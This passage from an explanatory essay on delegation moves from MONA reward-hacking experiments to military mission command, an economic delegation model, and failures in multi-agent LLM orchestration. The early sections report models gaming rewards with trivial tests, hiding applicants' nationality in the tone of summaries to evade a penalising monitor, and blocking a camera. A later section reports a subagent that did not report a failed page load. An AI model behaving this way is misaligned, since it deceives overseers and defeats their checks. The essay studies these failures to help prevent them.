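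Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then the program itself. A checker rewards the agent for correct tests, regardless of how much they cover, and the agent earns another reward if the program passes them. The rewards in the table are invented.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Later reward for program | Counts towards writing the tests: ordinary training | Counts towards writing the tests: MONA |
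|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step easy, whereas MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer them. If the overseer rated thorough tests slightly higher, MONA would favour them.

### Three ways to cheat

Farquhar and colleagues ran this programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google. The model had to write ten tests and then a program, and both training methods used the same rewards. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list of numbers, all ten tests used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the models trained with MONA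 earned less reward on their own tests but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The setup was somewhat artificial because Gemini was prompted to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. It was already so good at these problems that training would otherwise hardly have improved it.

In the second task, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It had to summarise each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. Another model penalised any summary that referred to nationality. The data was deliberately biased so that the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while checking whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the right answer only 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average score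 without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

MONA scored roughly 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher, although its summaries almost never triggered a penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only her nationality to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. They then changed the nationality on many applications without changing the correct answers. The ordinarily trained model's score dropped sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same.

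The penalty probably didn't cause the concealment. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded Gemini for mentioning nationality, and ordinary training still produced summaries that hid it in their tone. They suspect the model tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver one box. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then deliver both. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a program that did the task as intended. An agent that looked one step ahead delivered one box, while agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera.

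When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task reliably. Even with large errors, they could find a planning distance at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. With MONA, an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training also learned to stop.

These experiments cover only a few kinds of multi-step cheating. Both language tasks have just two steps, and only the grid required longer sequences.

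### When the overseer sees the result

Reward hacking can return when approval depends on what an action leads to, even though seeing the results might seem to make an overseer more reliable. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval of each summary on the decision that a separate, unchanging copy of the model made from it. The agent again conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, which influenced the copy's decisions, and the summaries received high approval because those decisions were correct.

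Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves of actions that would help them do it.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. The main experiments used this kind of approval.
3. The overseer relies on a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market (where people bet on outcomes).
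4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulation or in reality, and bases the approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

This complicates Christiano's suggestion that Hugh could use assistants and hindsight. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly bet on a high reward, without telling the overseer how the agent will get it. With hindsight, Hugh can see that a plan produced a good-looking result without seeing how it did so. For this approach to be safe, his helpers would have to explain why an action is good as well as predict its score.

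MONA doesn't prevent one-step hacks either. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also try to mislead the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. They consider one-step hacks easier to detect, but admit that very capable agents might need steps short enough to seriously limit what they can do.

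### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less of the measured reward than one trained to maximize it over the whole task. Some of this loss is intended, as in the loan task, where earning more than 0.4 required using nationality. But the agent also misses good strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognise. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. MONA probably wouldn't have taught AlphaGo this move, because a human overseer wouldn't have approved of it in advance.

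An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval measures how well a human expert would do after taking over from the agent, a perfectly trained agent that picks the best next action at every step does at least as well as the expert. An agent that only imitated the expert would at best equal them. In early 2025, the researchers nevertheless advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

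The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a program that already encoded the proper way to do the task. Overseers usually don't have such a program. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this approval with approval learned from examples. One simple model estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it was part of cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The table compares Heath's best run of this kind with results from neural networks that Farquhar and colleagues trained on the same task.

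| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, calculated approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they aren't an independent replication. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which uses no neural network.

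Learned approval prevented cheating in this run but also prevented most of the useful work. This could be because the approval was poor or because training was too short. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

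## Military orders and the economics of discretion

An officer in battle often can't ask a superior to approve the next step, because contact is lost or the opportunity would pass before an answer came. Many armies therefore give officers goals. In mission command, the usual translation of the German *Auftragstaktik*, the commander states a task and its purpose, and the subordinate chooses the means. If the plan fails, the subordinate must work out what the commander would want, much as Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, but with a stated purpose as a guide.

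### From Prussia to the US Army

The US Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces the idea to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. The Australian Army Research Centre's article *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* disputes that it came directly from those reforms. It dates the change to 1858, when Prince William became regent and told his generals to oppose premature intervention in their subordinates' work. Prince Friedrich Karl, who applied the new policy in his corps, recorded a story about a staff officer who had calmly carried out an order. A general told him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

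Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, supplied much of the reasoning. In *The Franco-German War of 1870–71*, he calls it a delusion to think that a plan of campaign can be fixed far ahead, because the first collision with the enemy creates a new situation. Under his 1869 instructions, which Vandergriff (2018) quotes in *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik*, higher authorities should issue shorter and more general orders, and each level below should add the detail it needs.

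Some Prussian generals objected. The "normal-tacticians" wanted binding, uniform procedures because they doubted that an infantry attack could deliver enough firepower if every officer improvised. The army decided in favour of independence in its 1888 field manual, but the argument continued into the next century.

Today's US version relies on a mission order and a commander's intent, both written by the commander. The mission order gives a unit its task and the reason for it, but not how to do it. The commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist at the end, which soldiers two levels down should be able to remember. If the orders no longer fit the situation, the US Army requires subordinates to depart from them. Subordinates must first consider whether the change serves the commander's intent, and whether its benefit outweighs the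 risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation. They should report beforehand if there is time. If they are unsure whether to ask or to act on a fleeting opportunity, they should act, provided they can stay within the intent. Christiano, by contrast, thinks Arthur should sometimes ask when the stakes are high.

The doctrine names seven principles that make this possible: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Competence is new in the 2019 edition, as Small Wars Journal points out. Most of the list corresponds to the five conditions for delegation by goal. Shared understanding, for example, includes a common professional language, so both sides have the concepts used to state the goal. Trust adds a condition on the overseer, since subordinates are more willing to use initiative if they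 believe the commander will stand by them when it goes wrong.

Commanders can give subordinates more freedom in some tasks than in others. Landing troops by helicopter requires exact timing, so the orders for the flight and landing are detailed. A pursuit requires less coordination, and detailed orders could cause subordinates to miss opportunities.

In 1864, Ulysses Grant asked William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but, as a check, asked to see his plan as early as possible. In his reply, Sherman said he would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies, which Grant's instruction had only implied.

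Armies have found mission command easier to adopt than to follow. The British Army announced in 1987 that it intended to adopt the doctrine, but an internal review in 2004 found that its orders in the Iraq War were substantially more detailed than those of twenty years earlier. General Townsend, the head of the US Army's training and doctrine command, acknowledges in *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere".

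### Sicily, Spicheren and Wörth

In July 1943, 3,400 American paratroopers were supposed to form a buffer in Sicily between the defenders and the beaches where the US Seventh Army would land. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones, which made the plan useless. According to a US Army manual, small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found nearby. They cut communication lines, blocked roads and captured 16 pillboxes that controlled key routes. Some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure, and some defenders stayed in their positions or surrendered to much smaller forces. The manual credits the story to a popular military website, so it may simplify what happened. Initiative worked well in this account because almost any damage behind the beaches served the purpose, and no group had to know what the others were doing.

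The Battle of Spicheren, on 6 August 1870, went differently. Moltke's plan for the war against France required the German armies to attack the enemy wherever they found him and to stay close enough together to attack with superior numbers. Headquarters had ordered the First Army, the weakest of the three, to halt near Tholey so that it wouldn't meet the main French force alone. Its commander, Steinmetz, was short of quarters there because he had to give up some villages to the Second Army and another corps was on its way to join him. He therefore marched his whole army towards the river Saar, where part of it got in the Second Army's way.

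One of his divisions, under General Kameke, reached Saarbrücken around noon, and French troops on the Spicheren heights opened fire. Kameke took them for the rearguard of a retreating army, which earlier French behaviour made plausible, and ordered an attack. They were in fact an entire corps in an exceptionally strong position, with a nearly inaccessible cliff at its centre. Only one of Kameke's brigades had arrived. Moltke writes that the Germans would certainly have waited for the rest of the division if they had known the enemy's strength. Other generals nearby hurried troops to the battle, two of them before receiving any orders, and the Germans eventually took the heights but suffered heavy losses.

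Kameke met the first requirement of the plan but violated the second. He understood the purpose and wanted to serve it, but his picture of the enemy was wrong. His side still won the battle, but with avoidable losses and a disrupted advance. The generals who marched without orders used the same discretion as Kameke, and they probably prevented a defeat.

On the same day at Wörth, the Crown Prince of Prussia ordered the Third Army to avoid starting a battle. General Kirchbach's corps was already so heavily engaged that he thought breaking off would be worse, so he fought on. The Bavarians on his right obeyed the order and withdrew, just when he needed them to attack the French flank. They later returned, and the Germans routed the French, but lost more than 10,000 men. The cavalry had stayed in its quarters because nobody had planned a battle, and it arrived too late to pursue the enemy that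 day. Kirchbach's decision may well have been right, but it would have worked better if his neighbours had made the same one. (Moltke considered it a duty to protect the reputations of victorious commanders, so his account may be kinder to both generals than the facts justify.)

During Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, Moshe Dayan gave his brigades a target, a route and 48 hours, and told them to report only their advances. At one point, one brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed this on a lack of strong control.

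### What subordinates do when the plan fails

Anecdotes can't show how often officers correctly judge what their commander would want. Lawrence Shattuck, who wrote *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000) with David Woods, tested this with four active US battalions. The study went like this:

1. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order, including a statement of intent.
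2. Four company commanders in each battalion had another week to write their own orders and explain them to him. They had been told only that this was practice in writing orders.
3. An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their tasks but could still help achieve the battalion's larger objective. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next.
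4. The battalion commander said what he would expect each company commander to do. The company commanders, who had his statement of intent, said what they would do. He then judged whether their answers matched his own.

This produced 32 decisions. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them, or 53 percent, as matches. In three of these, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by luck. In another three, the company commander's answer differed substantially from the battalion commander's, but the battalion commander accepted it because the reasoning was along the right lines. Without these six, 11 of the 32 decisions matched, or 34 percent.

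The lower figure is arguably too strict, because Army doctrine requires officers to agree on the outcome but not necessarily on the method. If the three answers along the right lines count as successes and only the lucky ones don't, the share is 14 of 32, or 44 percent. Some of the remaining answers may also have been good decisions that the battalion commander hadn't thought of. Even so, more than half of the decisions differed from what he wanted, in an exercise that gave the officers at each level a week to write their orders and put nobody in danger.

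The mismatches had several causes:

- Some company commanders made tactical errors. One wanted to move his unit when there wasn't enough time, and the enemy would have hit it from the side during the move.
- Some had information about enemy units but didn't use it.
- A few refused to act until they knew more.
- Some stuck to their assigned task even though a major event nearby threatened the larger objective.
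- Some disagreed with the battalion commander about what a doctrinal term meant.

The company commanders who succeeded had referred to the statement of intent, worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed had generally not consulted the statement. How long the officers had worked together, from one week to 21 months, made no apparent difference, although 16 company commanders are too few to rule out an effect.

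The statements of intent may be part of the problem. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander's long statement consisted mostly of instructions to each unit. When a subordinate later asked what his job was, the commander pointed to one task and told him that if he got it wrong, another unit wouldn't get through. That answer gave the subordinate a purpose he could still act on if the instructions failed.

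### A subordinate who wants slightly too much

Officers can also understand the intent and ignore it. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* reports that senior German officers in the Second World War often followed their own plans while claiming to obey an order "to destroy the enemy". The historian Marco Sigg found that high-level commanders regularly exceeded their orders in this way, while lower-level officers acted less independently than the doctrine's reputation suggests. He attributes their limited independence partly to better radio communication and to commanders who led from the front.

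The economist Bengt Holmström introduced a simple model of this problem in 1977. The subordinate knows more than the overseer but wants something slightly different. Suppose the decision is how far a unit should advance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the subordinate knows the right distance, x. The overseer considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the overseer's loss is the square of the error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The subordinate is bolder and wants to advance to x + b.

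If the overseer decides alone, the best choice is the middle, 0.5. The average loss is then

∫₀¹ (½ − x)² dx = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

If the subordinate has full discretion, the unit always goes b too far, so the loss is b², or 0.04 if b is 0.2. The subordinate's knowledge reduces the loss by more than the bias adds as long as b² is less than 1/12, or b is below about 0.29.

The overseer can do better with a cap, a line c that the unit may not cross. There are two cases:

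- If x is less than c − b, the subordinate's preferred distance is below the cap and the loss is b². This happens with probability c − b.
- If x is greater, the subordinate stops at the cap. The unit goes up to b too far when x is just above c − b, exactly the right distance when x equals c, and up to 1 − c too short when x is 1.

Adding the two cases gives an average loss of

L(c) = (c − b)b² + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

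The best cap is where the slope of this function is zero:

b² − (1 − c)² = 0, so c = 1 − b.

With this cap, the average loss is (1 − 2b)b² + 2b³/3, or b² − 4b³/3. For b = 0.2, the cap is at 0.8 and the average loss is 0.029. The table shows what happens at different right distances.

| Right distance | Full discretion | Squared error | Cap at 0.8 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
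| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

The cap never makes the overseer worse off than full discretion, even when it stops the unit too early. But it does not reduce the excess at short distances, so a unit that should stop at 0.3 still goes to 0.5.

| Bias b | Overseer decides alone | Full discretion | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
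| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A cap hardly matters when the subordinate's aims are nearly the same as the overseer's. At b = 0.3, full discretion is worse than no delegation, but capped discretion is still clearly better than either. At b = 0.5, the cap is 0.5 and the subordinate always chooses it, so the result is the same as if the overseer had given the order directly.

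Holmström showed that no other set of permitted distances beats a single cap in this setting. A more complicated rule might be better in other settings. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) identify conditions under which the overseer should permit one unbroken range of decisions, and show that these conditions hold if the two sides' preferences are similar enough.

### Advice, vetoes and broken promises

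An overseer could keep the decision and ask the subordinate for advice. The trouble is that a bolder subordinate has a reason to exaggerate, and the overseer knows it. For b = 0.2, the subordinate can credibly send at most two different messages, "short" and "long". The subordinate sends "short" only if the right distance is below 0.1, and the overseer then orders 0.05. Otherwise the overseer orders 0.55. Each order is the middle of the range that the message leaves open. A subordinate who knows that the right distance is exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, which is equally far from both orders, so the dividing line is stable. The average loss is

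(0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 ≈ 0.061.

Advice is better than no information but worse than full discretion, at 0.040. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows more generally that an overseer should prefer delegation to advice unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the overseer's uncertainty. A veto also usually makes the overseer worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. One likely reason is that subordinates who expect a veto propose what will pass, so their proposals reveal less of what they know.

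The overseer also has to keep the promise not to interfere. When a subordinate with b = 0.2 chooses 0.5, an overseer who knows the bias can infer that the right distance is 0.3 and will be tempted to order that instead. If the subordinate expects this, he will ask for 0.7 to get 0.5. The US Army requires its commanders to trust their subordinates for the same reason, since officers who expect to be overruled stop acting on what they know. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studies overseers who can make only partly binding promises and finds that a cap is still best when the bias is small, even if some distances are more likely than others.

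The subordinate must also respect the cap. Headquarters set one for Steinmetz when it told him to halt near Tholey, but he went beyond it.

Kameke's mistake doesn't fit the basic model, in which the subordinate always knows the right decision. In a later version, the subordinate has to spend effort to learn it. The best set of permitted decisions then has a cap and also excludes a range around the decision the subordinate would prefer without investigating. For b = 0.2, that decision would be 0.7, the average right distance plus the bias. Forbidding it gives the subordinate a reason to investigate. A rule against attacking with a single brigade might have had this effect at Spicheren, though it would also have forbidden the attack if the French really had been a rearguard.

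### What the model leaves out

The basic model isolates the last of the five conditions, the motive to pursue what the overseer meant. It assumes that the subordinate meets the other four and that both sides understand the decision in the same terms, so that a cap of 0.8 is the same point on the same scale for both.

Shattuck's results show how much this assumption matters. If b is zero, the model predicts no loss from full discretion. The company commanders had no obvious reason to want something different from their battalion commander, so their bias was probably small, but most of their decisions still differed from his. Some had misread the situation, and some used a word such as "delay" differently.

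A cap doesn't solve that problem, because officers can misunderstand the cap too. If a commander forbids an advance beyond "the ridge" and the map shows two ridges, an obedient subordinate may stop at the wrong one. Shattuck's study led to a training exercise meant to reveal such misunderstandings before they matter. The commander and each subordinate separately explain on video what the subordinate should do in several invented situations, then watch the recordings together and look for where their reasoning differs.

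## Language-model agents that hand tasks to other agents

The company commanders in Shattuck's study had a week to work on the battalion order, and they explained their plans to the officer who wrote it. A language model that receives a task from another language model usually gets a single message and starts work.

The model that sends the message is an orchestrator. It splits a person's request into parts and gives them to other models, its subagents. Each of these models is an agent, meaning a language model that repeatedly uses a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and chooses its next step. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes this arrangement in programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A subagent has its own instructions, a short list of permitted tools, and its own context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. When it finishes, it sends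 back its results without the pages it read, because those would fill up the orchestrator's context and make the orchestrator's decisions worse.

Subagents have general knowledge, but they usually lack the context of the request. Suppose someone has spent half an hour planning a family trip with an assistant and has mentioned a child in a wheelchair and a tight budget. If the assistant then tells a subagent only to find a good restaurant near the station, the subagent may well pick an expensive place at the top of a flight of stairs. The person stated both requirements to the assistant, but the assistant didn't pass them on.

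### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that answers research questions with the company's Claude models. It works like this:

1. A lead agent plans the research. It saves the plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one).
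2. The lead agent starts several subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each a task.
3. Each subagent searches, judges what it finds, refines its next search and eventually returns its findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and starts more subagents if something is missing.
5. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed, while the team found them. The question suits delegation because a subagent can look up one company's board without information about the others.

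The team also used far more computing. According to Anthropic, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so the team uses nearly four times as many as the single agent. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Some of the 90 percent gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work. A single agent with the same token budget would be a fairer comparison, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

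At first, the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others ran the same searches about 2025 supply chains. Each was a reasonable reading of the instruction, and no subagent had information about what the others were doing.

The developers then taught the lead agent to include four things in every brief: an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. An improved brief might look like this (the wording is invented):

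> Find out which types of chip were hard to get in 2025, and why. Use manufacturers' reports and trade statistics. Another agent is covering the car industry. Return a table with a source for each row.

This instruction is longer than the old one, but it still states a goal and lets the subagent choose its own searches. Most of the added text is information the subagent could not have found by searching, such as how the work is divided and what kind of answer the lead agent can use.

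The developers discovered other requirements only when something went wrong. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, so the developers wrote rules for how many agents and tool calls to use. A simple factual question now gets one agent and three to ten tool calls, and a comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each. Human testers also noticed that the agents tended to choose content farms (websites that mass-produce articles to rank high in search results) over academic papers, so the developers added guidance on source quality. They don't report how much each change helped.

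The lead agent in the 2025 design also couldn't correct subagents while they were working. It waited for the whole group to finish, so a misunderstanding in a brief could waste an entire round of searches.

### How multi-agent systems fail

Anthropic's examples come from one system and its developers. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for patterns across seven systems. Human experts read records of the agents' work and listed 14 types of failure in three groups. A language model then used the list to label a larger set of 1,642 records.

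| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | An agent disobeys its task or steps outside its role | 44.2% |
| Coordination | An agent drifts off the task or ignores another agent's input | 32.3% |
| Checking | The system checks its result badly or not at all | 23.5% |

These shares are approximate, and other charts in the paper show different ones. The "specification" group also includes cases where an agent disobeys a clear instruction, so better briefs would not prevent all of the 44 percent.

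One record can contain several failures. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, counted at least one coordination failure in 53.3 percent of the same records, then estimated how often a single handoff from one agent to another goes off target. If that happens with probability q, independently each time, the chance of at least one such failure in h handoffs is

1 − (1 − q)^h.

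The estimate for q is 6.1 percent, or about one brief in sixteen. That rate matters because many systems pass work back and forth a dozen times or more. The table applies the formula to the typical number of handoffs in three systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT divide programming work among roles such as programmer and reviewer, and Magentic is a general-purpose system with an orchestrator.

| System | Median number of handoffs | Chance of a failure, by the formula | Records with a coordination failure |
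|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 14 | 59% | 62% |
| Magentic | 17 | 66% | 60% |
| MetaGPT | 4 | 22% | 63% |

The formula fits ChatDev and Magentic fairly well. MetaGPT fails much more often than four handoffs can explain, and according to He's analysis, the excess comes from the system itself. The evidence that failures rise with the number of handoffs comes mostly from Magentic. A run that goes wrong also tends to loop and produce extra handoffs, which makes each handoff look riskier than it is. The true failure rate per handoff may therefore be below 6 percent.

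### Briefs that leave something out

The orchestrator can have a requirement in its context and fail to pass it on. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator builds AI applications for a person, and a coding subagent writes the programs. Each call to the subagent starts a new conversation, and the subagent receives only what the orchestrator writes in that call.

Suppose the person's software expects to find the application's answer in a field named "verdict", but the brief doesn't mention the name. The subagent writes a program that reaches the right answer and puts it in a field named "result", where the software never looks. *AppSci-Bench* traces such failures to one of three causes:

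- The orchestrator never obtained the field name from the person.
- The orchestrator had the name, but none of its briefs contained it.
- The subagent received the name and still made a mistake.

In 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9 percent, the orchestrator had a required name and never passed it on. Most of these builds were for compliance review, where they scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. A single agent can't lose the name this way, because it both reads the specification and writes the code.

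A missing detail does less damage if the subagent notices it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office work shared among specialised agents, describes handoffs in which one agent asks another to process an article but doesn't include its text. The second agent then asks for the article or stalls, and either response reveals the omission. The subagent looking for a restaurant can't tell that anything is missing, because its task makes sense without any mention of the wheelchair.

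An orchestrator could prevent omissions by forwarding the whole conversation to every subagent, but that would refill the contexts that delegation was supposed to keep short. In some tasks, a subagent also shouldn't have all the information. A coding agent that can read the reviewer's private checklist might write code that passes the checklist and does little else. Dayan and Hinton's managers hid information from their sub-managers by design, whereas an orchestrator has to decide what to include in each brief.

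*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill separately. Each of its 110 scenarios has two to six roles, such as dispatcher, coder and reviewer, and seven to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model has to give each role exactly the pieces that role needs. One piece is a decoy, such as advice on how to format prompts, which might help the model write the briefs but is useless to the agents that receive them. In one version of the test the model lists the pieces for each role, and in the other it writes the briefs.

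Across 33 commercial models, only 17.2 percent of answers were entirely right. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 62.0 percent right, ahead of two newer GPT-5.6 models at 42.7 and 35.7 percent. On average, the models gave a role something it didn't need about 2.2 times per answer, while GPT-5.5 did so about once every two answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did poorly for a model so good at programming.

The scoring is strict, since one unnecessary piece in one brief makes the whole answer wrong. Sun and colleagues graded the briefs without running the subagents, so the results don't show how many of these errors would have harmed the subagents' work. A coder can probably ignore a paragraph of formatting advice, but probably can't work around a missing file name.

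### Briefs that add something false

An orchestrator may also add details of its own. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, gave four models short lists of facts to look up: the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel Prize winners, countries' economic growth rates and the launch years of products. Some of the facts were more recent than the models' training data, so the models could find them only by searching.

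Each model worked in four setups. In the first two, it answered from memory or searched for itself. In the third, it acted as an orchestrator that had to delegate each item to a copy of itself with a search tool. In the fourth, the orchestrator could either delegate each item or answer it from memory. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Method | Earlier facts | Later facts |
|---|---|---|
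| Memory only | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Compulsory delegation | 77% | 66% |

For earlier facts, compulsory delegation made no difference to accuracy on average. For later facts, it lowered accuracy by nine percentage points, although the subagents were the same models with the same search tool. The largest drop was GPT-5's on recent growth rates, from 89 percent for the single agent to 35 percent with compulsory delegation.

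Stojanovska and colleagues read the messages between the agents to find out why. One orchestrator was asked for the publication year of a book called *The Calamity Club*, but told its subagent to find the release year of a film with that title. The book was too recent for the orchestrator to know, so it guessed what the title referred to and put the guess in the brief. The original question would have been a better brief.

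This result is compatible with Anthropic's experience that longer briefs work better, because the added details are of different kinds. Only the orchestrator can tell a subagent what the person wants and what the other subagents are doing. The subagent is about to look up the facts about the world for itself, so the orchestrator's opinion of them can help only if it is right.

Information also got lost on the way back to the orchestrator. One orchestrator told its subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocks automated visitors. The subagent couldn't open the page but didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. In another case, the subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator recalled the year as 2022 and concluded that the subagent was wrong.

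Telling subagents to report failed searches helped only a little. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Most of the lists also had only four or five items, which left little for delegation to improve. A single agent can easily keep the publication years of five books in one context, but a list of the directors of every technology company in the S&P 500 would have several hundred names.

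### When splitting the work pays

Rong He's paper tries to work out how large a task must be before delegation is worthwhile. In its model, N findings pass through k levels of agents, where k is 1 for a single agent and 2 for an orchestrator with subagents. The number that reach the final answer is

C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^0.66.

Here C is the chance that a single finding survives being summarised once, which the paper puts at 0.571, and μ is the chance that a brief stays on target, 0.939. The exponent is below 1 because an agent overlooks a larger share of its material as the material grows. For 100 findings, the model gives these results:

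| Levels of agents | Findings in the final answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 3.4 |

Each extra level loses almost half of what is left. Splitting the material into smaller portions doesn't make up for this, because every portion still goes through another summary.

The value of C is a rough measurement. It is based on whether research agents that received search results mentioned them in their next message, so a result the agent had no use for counts as lost. Summaries that subagents write for an orchestrator may preserve more. Anthropic suggests avoiding some of these summaries by having subagents save long results in files and send the orchestrator only a reference.

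Delegation has advantages that this formula leaves out. Fewer errors get into the orchestrator's context, and short contexts are cheaper to process. When cost is included, the model predicts that two levels deliver more than one for the same money once a task involves about 400 findings. Typical programming sessions are much smaller, with a median of 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex. Of 7,244 recorded sessions from these two tools, 7.8 percent used a subagent. Those sessions tended to delegate early, and delegation didn't become more likely as the context filled.

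More communication among the agents does not necessarily help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared an orchestrator and its subagents with a hybrid in which the subagents also communicate with each other. The hybrid took about 44 turns instead of 28 and did not succeed more often.

### Asking about what the user took for granted

In the cases so far, the orchestrator had the missing information or could have left the question alone. Sometimes only the user has the information and doesn't think to mention it. An agent could ask about everything, but answering a long list of questions would cancel much of the benefit of delegating. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, by Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, presents a method for choosing which questions to ask.

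Their idea is that people leave out what they consider unavoidable. A tourist who asks the way to a museum may be looking forward to walking through the old town, but if every route the tourist knows goes through it, there seems to be no reason to mention it. A guide who knows other routes can then take the tourist to the museum by metro, bypassing the old town.

The method looks for bottlenecks, which are states that every path to the goal passes through. It lists the bottlenecks on each map the user might have in mind and treats them as candidates for unstated subgoals. It then checks which combinations of candidates the agent can achieve and asks only as many questions as it needs to find a satisfactory plan or establish that there is none.

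In a made-up city, every route on the tourist's map crosses the old bridge, then the market square, then the cathedral yard. Several streets connect each place to the next, so no single street is a bottleneck. The agent knows that the bridge is closed and that two metro lines go to the museum. The red line stops at the square and the blue line stops at the cathedral, but no metro route passes through both. The agent asks about the bridge first.

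| Wants to cross the bridge? | Wants to see the square? | Wants to see the cathedral? | Result | Questions |
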